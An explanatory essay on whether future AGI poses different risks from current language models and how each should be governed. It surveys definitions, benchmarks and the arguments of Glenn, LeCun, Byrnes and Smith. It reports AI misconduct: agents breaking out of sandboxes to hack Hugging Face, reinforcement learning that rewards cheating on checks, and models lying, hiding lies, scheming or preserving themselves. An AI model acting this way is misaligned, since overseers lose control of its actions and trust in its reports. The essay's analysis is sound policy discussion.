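# Do future AGI systems pose different risks from current language models, and should they be governed differently?

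## What is AGI, and how does it differ from today's language models?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly defined, is artificial intelligence that can do nearly any mental task a capable human can. OpenAI and several of its competitors have made building it their stated goal. The systems they sell today grew out of language models. These are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train them to predict text, then train them further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Some researchers and policy advocates hold that AGI will differ in kind from these systems, pose its own dangers, and need its own rules. Others expect AGI to develop gradually from present systems, and would prepare for it by studying and regulating what already exists. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because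 people use "AGI" to mean several things and rely on a picture of today's AI that is some years out of date.

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the risks of technology, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to a group of researchers who needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, recounts this history. The group was small and unfashionable. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Ben Goertzel, one of its pioneers, as saying that colleagues in the 1990s thought anyone who spoke of real thinking machines was a nutcase.

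### How developers build a current system

Training begins with a huge collection of human writing, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes in a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. If it gives the true next token probability p, its error is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This is called imitation learning because the network improves to the extent that its output resembles what people wrote. The task is broader than it sounds, because predicting the last line of a worked physics problem is much easier for a system that can do the physics. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes a similar point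 to Musser, arguing that next-word prediction requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and makes possible tasks nobody trained the model for.

After this stage, a network continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. To make it behave like an assistant, developers train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and then on judgements about which of two responses is better. ChatGPT was roughly this kind of system when it was released in 2022, and many people still picture such a system when they hear "language model".

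Reinforcement learning then became a much larger part of training. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or software that must pass certain tests. The model produces many attempts, usually with long written reasoning, and the program scores them. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so. Because the reward does not depend on whether a person would have worked that way, the model can surpass its human examples, but it can also learn tricks that pass the check without solving the problem.

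Engineers turn a model into an agent by putting ordinary software, called a harness, around it. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a click on a button. The harness executes the command and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next command. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), so long jobs require some form of memory. The older method was to summarize the work so far whenever the window filled up, but the summary could omit details such as why an earlier fix had failed. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a better method for OpenAI's September 2026 model of the same name. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the model can keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows.

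The harness can greatly change how well the same model scores. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of machine intelligence, ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), another essay on Huxiu (虎嗅网), concludes that measurement and regulation should cover the whole combination of model, memory, tools and permissions.

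The most capable AI models, which most current rules call "frontier" models, are now agents rather than simple chatbots. They operate computers, write and run their own programs, and work through tasks with many steps.

### Competing definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If so, the threshold can move while the AI stays the same. For some years, money also depended on the definition. Under OpenAI and Microsoft's October 2025 agreement, an independent panel would have had to confirm any declaration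 of AGI, and its confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. In April 2026, according to the second Huxiu essay, the companies replaced that condition with fixed dates, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for Microsoft's licence.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed separating narrow AI systems from general ones and grading both by performance. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists the six levels as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better, and "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The original table, which ESSEC Metalab reproduces, put ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals under "Emerging AGI". DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds a taxonomy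 of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact measure. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a standard psychological theory of human abilities, it divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. The domain scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored 10 in mathematics and in reading and writing, 4 in working memory, and 0 in storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of a simple average because strength in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and no ability to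 form lasting memories would score 90, which looks close to AGI even though the system might be quite unlike a human mind.

The most demanding definition comes from Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a think tank, and chaired a panel on AGI for the UN's Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, he writes that an AGI could learn, act autonomously on novel problems, and edit its own code to become more and more intelligent. He counts generative AI as narrow and places agents in a grey area between narrow and general. Because his definition includes the properties that worry people, anyone who adopts it has already accepted much of the case that AGI is more dangerous than a chatbot. ARC Prize instead defines AGI by its ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

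The definitions differ most in which properties they require.

| Definition | What an AGI must do | Act on its own? | Learn new things? | Improve itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Separate scale | Yes | No |
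| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten domains | No | Yes | No |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Glenn | Solve novel problems at or beyond human level | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers disagree about whether the chatbots of 2023 were AGI. DeepMind classed them as the lowest grade of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-4 27% of the way there, and Glenn did not count them as AGI at all. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the UN group, divides AGI into three stages. "Early AGI" equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and Glenn notes that some people think it has arrived. Astra, a newer model, fits that description but not that of "Mid AGI", which rewrites its own code and which Glenn put two to five years away.

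Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans in essentially every domain. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, set the bar higher still. Their ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They borrow the underlying scale from Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined the intelligence of an agent π as

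Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in each, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so that simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute this number. Its use is conceptual: it describes a continuum on which the human level is one point among many, with no step in the curve to mark it. Glenn's ASI differs in kind as well as degree, because it sets its own goals and acts independently of human control. In the DeepMind report superintelligence is a matter of capability alone, and whether people could control it remains an open question.

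### Four properties, and how far the agents of late 2026 have them

Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were already general despite being barely articulate. Today's agents are broad, but their abilities are very uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra solves 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but scores 72.6% on a test of everyday computer tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the company's measures of professional work. Astra's predecessor scored less than half as much on AutomationBench. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". They expect the first AGI to be well above human level on many tasks from the start, because this unevenness will probably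 persist.

*Autonomy over long periods.* *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) distinguishes directed autonomy, which is how much a system can get done once told to act, from self-direction, which is whether it takes up goals unasked. Agents have a good deal of directed autonomy. According to the first Huxiu essay, Astra could finish jobs of about 12 hours unaided at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%. That drop matters to anyone leaving an agent in charge. The same essay mentions a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too freely, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Agents show less self-direction. They typically start work when a user gives them a task, though they make some choices within it. Astra can ask the user a question and keep working in the meantime. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions,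 except on consequential decisions, where it waits for an answer.

*Learning after deployment.* People keep learning on the job, but a deployed model's weights ordinarily stay as they were at the end of training, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Within a single task, however, the newest models learn fast. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models on the unfamiliar games. Four months later, Astra reached 62.7% even with the plainer harness, and with the fuller one it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It devised a shorthand for the rules of each game. In another set-up it wrote small programs. For a maze game with guards, it began with a route-finder, added rules for combat and then a model of the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against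 what happened. But as the first Huxiu essay notes, the model discards each notation after use and cannot accumulate such inventions across tasks. Saved notes help, much as a diary helps someone with amnesia, but nobody has shown that notes alone are enough.

*Ability to improve itself.* Glenn means a system that rewrites its own code. Genewein and colleagues describe a looser loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the research yields better AI, and people may or may not remain part of the process. They think it plausible that models already help by producing training data for their successors, but judge that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". This property gets so much attention because it could make growth hyperbolic rather than exponential. If capability x grows in proportion to itself, dx/dt = kx, it doubles at regular intervals. If more capable systems also raise the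 rate of growth, the simplest case is dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and x reaches infinity at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀). No physical process can reach infinity, because shortages of some input slow the growth and bend the curve into an S. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when that would happen for AI research.

### Does AGI already exist?

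In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that it does. Their argument, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, starts from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. No sharp test exists, but people recognise clear cases. They credit each other with general intelligence based on conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. Chen and colleagues argue that language models qualify by the same standard, since their performance exceeds what anyone demands of an individual person.

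Several critics deny that behaviour is enough to establish intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, uses an old counterexample in which a big enough look-up table gives the right reply to every typed input, though nobody would call it intelligent. He says people infer intelligence in others from their behaviour and from knowing that a human brain produced it, and that the second basis is missing for a machine. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the view that behaviour is enough to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does. Maudlin's example holds as a point about concepts, but it tells us less about actual models, which cannot have stored the answers to games that are new to them.

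Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that engineers built language models and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction, which explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain. This requirement seems to me too strong, because no computer program could meet it, however capable. Optimising token prediction also describes only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning can then adjust a model's weights for success at tasks, often in ways that no human text exemplifies.

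Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the fullest reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accept that language models score well on tests but deny that this shows general intelligence. Developers can train a model for a benchmark, and a model that does well on one may fail when conditions change slightly. Models can also reach the same answers as people while judging differently. In an experiment on the reliability of news sources, language models often agreed with human raters' final classifications, but they gave confident verdicts where the evidence was thin and the humans held back. The three conclude that current systems fall short of the original meaning of AGI because they lack persistent goals, struggle with long-horizon reasoning, and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

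Their article predates the autumn of 2026, and some of its claims now look weaker. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are hard to attribute to rehearsal, although ARC Prize itself cautions that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite endings. Astra also improved a bound on the gaps between primes, one term of which had stood for more than 80 years. That result fits poorly with their view that AI's mathematical successes mostly recombine known techniques on obscure problems. Their points about goals and misplaced confidence have held up better.

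Other objections concern what belongs in the definition. Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form independent goals, but argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. Their example is an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, objects that the ability to form new goals in novel situations may be part of what makes intelligence general. Daniel Story notices that Chen and colleagues shift their argument, first defining AGI by what humans can do, then dismissing the demand that it also control a body as human-centred bias. To the objection that language models learn slowly, Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. That is fair if AGI is judged by current performance, but it misses the point for anyone who, like ARC Prize, defines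 general intelligence as efficient learning.

Astra's release renewed the argument over whether AGI has arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence to call it AGI was lacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing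 term".

In his announcement, Huang praised a model that works quickly through spreadsheets, software and mathematics when someone gives it a task. Glenn's proposals for licensing and a UN agency address a different kind of machine, one able to rewrite itself. A legislator who read the announcement alongside Glenn's warnings might reasonably but mistakenly suppose that such a machine was now on sale.

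## What does the debate confuse?

Glenn thinks that mistakes like this one begin when people use the single word "AI" for several technologies that have different effects and need different regulation. He separates narrow AI, such as software that drives a car or diagnoses cancer, from AGI that can rewrite itself and from superintelligence that people cannot control.

He wants separate rules mainly because he thinks AGI could do damage by acting on its own. With earlier technologies, he argues, the chief danger was that people would misuse them. People could misuse AGI too, so governments would have to regulate both its users and its independent actions. A law against using a chatbot for fraud works by deterring fraudsters, so it would deter nobody if an autonomous system committed the fraud while carrying out a task that its owner thought harmless.

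Before ChatGPT, researchers had a related disagreement over "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists worried about problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and futurists about radically more capable AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) replied in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sets of concerns were connected, because policies and collaborations formed around present problems could affect distant outcomes. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels mixed up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. They illustrated this confusion with a response to the philosopher Nick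 Bostrom, who had warned that superhuman AI could threaten human existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered him with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive.

Glenn's charge of conflation applies to at least four inferences, and people who make one of them often object to another. Each inference moves from a belief about one kind of AI to a conclusion about a different kind, so it needs a premise connecting the two.

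### "Chatbots blunder, so AGI is no threat"

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) objects that people keep answering worries about AI with doubts about language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has such doubts himself. He expects a different kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, to radically change the world, and thinks language models never will, but he is still very worried about AI. One example he gives of the mistake is an essay by Venkatesh Rao, which argues that a model trained on internet text will not be a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body could be. Byrnes replies that someone will then sooner or later build the AI with the robot body, and that Rao should have asked whether it would be dangerous. Another example is Sarah Constantin's "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer". Constantin accepted that AGI would kill everyone by default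 and that preventing this might be impossible. She disputed only that it would happen soon and through bigger language models, so Byrnes suggests the title did not fit her argument.

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note regretting the word "plateau". Chess programs get stronger with every version without coming any closer to taking over the world, and he thinks language models might likewise keep improving at some things while never getting good at others. This makes his view harder to refute, since a record score counts against it only if the test requires an ability they still lack. But he does give one example in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), where he predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human intervention.

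If nobody were going to build anything better, chatbots' blunders would be a valid reason to think AGI will be harmless. Constantin once believed something close to that premise, assuming that researchers who departed from the prevailing approach would wreck their careers and find no funding. In *Rethinking AI*, she withdraws that assumption, citing among other things the $675 million that investors had put into the robot maker Figure AI. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the bolder prediction that if language models stopped improving, the leading labs would spend a few months trying alternatives they already know of, and progress would then resume. Nobody can check that forecast before such a stall happens, but there is already good evidence for Constantin's more modest claim that people with a halfway credible alternative will get funding.

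Some of that evidence comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He spent 12 years running AI research at Meta, then left to found AMI Labs with a reported $1 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes his plan to build "world models", which are meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. LeCun considers language models useful but thinks they will not lead to real intelligence. He is also the best-known sceptic about AI catastrophe. But the limits of language models can hardly be why he is calm about AI in general, since he is trying to build something without those limits.

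His better argument is about timing. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports that in a 2023 Financial Times interview he called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone has a design that can rival a cat's ability to learn. He compared regulating AI before then to regulating aviation before modern aeroplanes existed. Econlib's *Is AI Dumber Than a Cat?* quotes him making much the same point about house cats in 2024, in reply to a researcher who thought controlling superhuman systems was an urgent problem.

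This argument justifies waiting only if work done before the design exists is mostly useless, and if there is enough time to do the work between the first promising design and the first dangerous system. LeCun asserts the second. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report on the Korean site iNews24, he said at an event in Seoul in October 2026 that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. Byrnes expects almost the opposite. He guesses that once his new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will be between 0 and 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence. He admits that this estimate is unusual. It rests on his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain has and language models lack.

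Neither Byrnes nor LeCun can prove his timetable, so an important question is what people should do while they are unsure. When someone told Byrnes that nothing guarantees AI progress will not stall for decades, he answered that a guarantee was the wrong threshold. He called the attitude a reversal of Pascal's wager, in which people fail to prepare for a danger because there is a slight chance it will not happen. That is a good reply to anyone who would wait for certainty, but it does not address LeCun's other claim, that nobody can do useful safety work on a machine that has not yet been designed.

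### "Chatbots are friendly, so AGI will be"

In Seoul, LeCun responded to warnings from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people might be unable to control AI. According to 박, part of his answer was that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) so that they do not give dangerous replies. This part of his answer was about existing models, although the warnings were about where AI is heading.

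To extend the reassurance to AGI, LeCun would need to show that AGI will resemble a language model closely enough for the same training to work on it, and that the training will keep working as the system becomes more capable. That is hard for him to argue because he expects a different technology to replace language models, and he does not rely on fine-tuning to make that technology safe. *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes a talk in which he calls for systems that are safe "by design" and contrasts them with language models. AMI Labs outlines a design in which the system predicts the consequences of its possible actions, then plans a sequence of them within safety guardrails. Those guardrails may work, but ChatGPT's good behavior is almost no evidence either way.

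Gradual progress would help only if people noticed when a training method was becoming less effective and acted on it. Otherwise, the method could work a little less well on each new model until it failed on one that mattered.

The inference is stronger for someone who expects AGI to be a language model. Byrnes says he would be slightly less concerned if he believed that the most familiar kind of language model could become world-changing AI. He worries more about the other paradigm, which he expects to be far more prone to scheming and deception.

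The friendliness of present systems also matters. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about this and similar incidents. LeCun said the agents had done what people asked of them, and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them. If he is right, the break-in shows no malice, but it does show that a model can be polite in conversation and still cross a serious boundary when a task leads there. His remedy, a better sandbox, would be needed only because the agent's friendliness was not enough.

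Pessimists make the same leap in the other direction. Glenn cites deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in current frontier models as one reason to fear AGI. But he also writes that AGI is "fundamentally different", and if so, it is unclear why it would behave as they do. Anyone who uses bad behaviour in today's models as evidence about AGI needs a reason to think it will carry over, just as LeCun needs one for good behaviour.

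### "AGI would be dangerous, so today's products are"

A few months after ChatGPT's release, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2023), in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, accused people of transferring their fears of AGI to language models. He argued that when people meet a stranger who talks well, they assume the stranger also has the other parts of human intelligence. He compared a language model to a fake hand in a sleeve, which makes people assume there is an arm attached. The models of that time ran only when someone typed a prompt, and they could only produce text.

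Smith then listed ways in which humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and killer robots, and asked how a text generator could cause each one. He argued that it would be absurd to let a chatbot's answer decide whether to launch missiles, and that robots were not controlled by written prose. A terrorist could use a chatbot to learn how to make a weapon, but, he argued, a determined search of the literature would find the same information. A chatbot might also talk people into something terrible, but cults and despots already do that, and in his view a civilisation that could not survive bad advice was doomed anyway. He allowed that AGI might kill everyone if it ever existed.

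Readers objected in the comments that hardly anyone held the view Smith was attacking. They wrote that people who worried about AI saw language models as evidence that progress was fast, that companies were racing and that AI was hard to control. Smith had conceded that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent pessimist, would not call OpenAI's existing products the superintelligence he feared.

The inference more often appears as a policy that restricts today's development because of what it might lead to. One example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 campaign to pause "giant AI experiments". Another is Senator Bernie Sanders's push for legislation that would both halt AI development and ban superintelligence (진, 2026, *돈 쏟아부은 투자자도, 개발사 CEO도 "브레이크 밟자"…AI 열풍에 제동 걸리나*). Such policies make sense if the development they stop is on the path to the dangerous system. Byrnes thinks a pause on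 very large models would probably help if language models lead to transformative AI, and would probably backfire if they do not. Researchers who could no longer train bigger models would put more effort into better algorithms, which he thinks are the missing ingredient. He offers no measurement to support this guess about how researchers would respond.

Byrnes also sees a danger in campaigns that present language models as the problem. Researchers trying to build a more powerful kind of AI can agree that language models are bad and offer their own work as the solution. He writes that almost everyone he can think of in this line of research already describes it with words that suggest safety, such as "controllability" and "robustness". He believes most of them are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince regulators too. AMI Labs fits his description. Its website promises a "new breed"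 of AI with persistent memory and the ability to reason and plan, and calls these systems "controllable and safe".

The company's promise may still be true despite that resemblance, and a system that plans within explicit guardrails might be easier to control than a language model. But if campaigners have taught the public only to fear language models, they have given people no reason to examine the promise closely. Campaigners could avoid this problem by naming the properties they fear, such as long-term planning without supervision, whatever kind of AI has them.

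Smith changed his mind about part of his argument in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written three years later. He says he would have been right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". A chatbot is one way of using a language model, and he had missed that the same model could write software and run it with little human help. He now imagines AI disabling the software that farm machinery depends on, though he thinks people could probably call in a rival AI to repair it. His greatest fear is that a terrorist will use AI to design lethal viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them. He cites a test on troubleshooting laboratory work in which expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8%. His old comparison with a search engine does not explain this result. He still doubts that robots will exterminate anyone soon,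 because AI needs people to act for it in the physical world and lacks a long memory.

The 2023 argument failed because it depended on abilities that language models did not yet have. Engineers added some of them within three years, without having to settle whether the result was AGI. Smith's virus scenario does not depend on AGI either, since the wish to kill comes from a person. Byrnes, who argues from the other side, concedes in the discussion below his 2023 essay that language models might be dangerous enough to overpower humanity even if better algorithms exist, though he did not expect it. So today's products, or their near successors, could be dangerous, but anyone who says so has to show what those products can do.

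### "We regulate chatbots, so AGI is covered"

The UN General Assembly has adopted two resolutions on AI, one proposed by the United States and one by China. There is also a Global Digital Compact and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics. Glenn calls the resolutions good beginnings, but says all these efforts address current forms of AI and leave out AGI. His opponents, as he describes them, consider new UN bodies premature until someone identifies gaps in what the existing agencies can do. In effect, they assume AGI is covered until someone proves otherwise. Glenn answers that international agreements take years to negotiate, as climate change has shown, and that the race to build AGI will continue in the meantime. This is a strong argument for starting early, but Glenn does not identify the gap his opponents asked for, because he never says which existing rule would fail to apply to an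 AGI, or why.

Byrnes describes one way rules could miss AGI. Governments can monitor language models because training a leading one takes an enormous data centre, which few companies can afford. He guesses that his new kind of AI could reach human level with about one consumer graphics card, even counting its training. Tens of thousands of people and groups could then build it, and monitoring every giant data centre would help only a little. If AGI instead comes from a successor to Astra, trained by OpenAI on still more computing power, governments could easily find it through the same monitoring.

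Even a rule that applies to AGI may do little to make it safe. A requirement to filter out instructions for making weapons would apply to an AGI that answered questions, but would do nothing to stop one that acted on its own. The claim that the rules cover AGI therefore assumes both that they will apply to whoever builds it and that they address what it might do.

LeCun and Glenn both doubt that anyone can govern AGI with rules designed for today's AI. LeCun's aviation analogy implies that regulators should wait until they can see what they are regulating, while Glenn wants new institutions before AGI arrives. Byrnes sees a practical obstacle to both plans. The research he fears most consists of people experimenting with small models and publishing the results, and he thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate that.

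### Do Glenn's categories fit the systems of 2026?

A regulator who accepted Glenn's case for separate rules would have to decide which rules applied to each product. His categories make this difficult, because he counts generative AI as narrow and leaves agents in a grey area. The agents he has in mind break a question into steps, adapt the answer to the user's style and ask for more information when they need it. Astra can do all that, but it can also operate a computer and work for hours on a software project.

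The same model, with identical weights, can fall into several categories. Astra is generative AI when it answers a question in a chat window and an agent when it works in Codex. It could also count as "Early AGI" in Glenn's own UN slides.

His distinction between human misuse and independent action is more useful, but he is wrong to treat harm from a system's own actions as a new problem that AGI will bring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to his grey area, and no person had to direct the attack. Glenn's analogy for the three kinds of AI is also hard to reconcile with his insistence on separating them. He compares narrow AI to young children, AGI to teenagers and superintelligence to adults, and says parents must pay attention to the transitions. But a child and the adult it becomes are the same person, so the comparison suggests that AGI will grow out of existing systems,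 as people who want to prepare by regulating those systems believe.

Legislators could keep his distinction without using his categories by attaching rules to particular properties, such as how long a system runs unsupervised, what it can reach over the internet, and whether it can modify itself. An agent that runs unsupervised for a day and can access outside computers would then face rules on independent action, whether or not anyone called it AGI.

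## Why might an AGI be dangerous in ways a language model is not?

Basing rules on a system's properties makes sense only if those properties make it more dangerous. The main arguments that they do concern how an AI becomes competent, what it could gain by controlling its own reward, whether it keeps learning after release, and how many copies run at once. Few of these arguments apply only to AGI. Developers already build agents by combining imitation with reinforcement learning, so it matters how far each argument applies to those agents.

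### Imitating people or searching for results

An AI that acted at random would essentially never found and run companies for years, or invent a new field of science. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that, in practice, an AI could find the right actions in only two ways. It could imitate skilled people, after developers train it to predict what they would do. Or it could search for actions that bring about some future result, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms search this way, since researchers design them to maximise a score by whatever means work.

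A language model that imitates people picks up their scruples along with their skills, because most people are not ruthless. An AGI that searches for whatever actions get results lacks this source of restraint. For example, if a programmer rewards an AI whenever a person is happy, the AI might get the highest score by forcibly drugging that person. Programmers can penalize lying only when someone notices the lie, so the penalty encourages an AI to hide its lies as much as to be honest.

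Watching decent people would not solve this. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes an agent without social instincts that sees someone queue for ice cream. It learns that queueing produces ice cream and that nobody objects. It will queue if it already wants ice cream, but it gains no desire to fit in. By contrast, pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, directly makes the model more likely to write what people write in a given situation.

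In 2025 Byrnes attributed 99% of a language model's competence to imitation. He illustrated this with invented probabilities that a model will correctly prove a difficult theorem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times and the later stages double it about 8 times, so pretraining accounts for 95% of the doublings. The later stages matter more to a user than that share suggests, because they turn a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. Byrnes accepts that his rule may stop holding if developers do much more reinforcement learning, and thinks people should then worry more about scheming.

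Byrnes expects this extra training to make a model less nice. In his account, pretraining mostly produces behaviour that is nice and stays nice, along with some that is incoherent and a little that is nice only until there is an opportunity for betrayal. Training on human feedback removes much of the incoherence, but the people giving the feedback cannot tell the two kinds of niceness apart. Training on checkable tasks then favours cheating wherever it works. As evidence that it does, Byrnes cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors did, though he grants that better-designed tasks would reduce the damage. He has no measurement of how much niceness a model loses for a given gain in competence.

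Byrnes therefore argues that if language models remain mainly imitators, they will never get far beyond what people have already worked out. Somebody will then reach superintelligence by another method, which will have to get its power from searching for results. If somebody instead modifies language models so that they do get far beyond human knowledge, the modification must have added the same kind of search. Byrnes expects the new method, but he thinks the resulting AI will be ruthless by default in both cases, unless researchers first invent a way to prevent it.

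To explain what he means by getting far beyond human knowledge, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have built up new sciences and technologies, as people did without anyone giving them training data. The models would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. Byrnes claims that errors would pile up unless the models judged ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this selection would dilute the influence of the original human text until little remained.

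Evidence from 2026 bears on this only indirectly. Astra's new bound on prime gaps went a step beyond its training data, but Byrnes already accepts that language models can take single steps like that. Developers have also given recent models a lot of reinforcement learning, so such successes may mean that developers have begun to add the search he warns about, and may be only weak evidence of how far imitation alone can reach.

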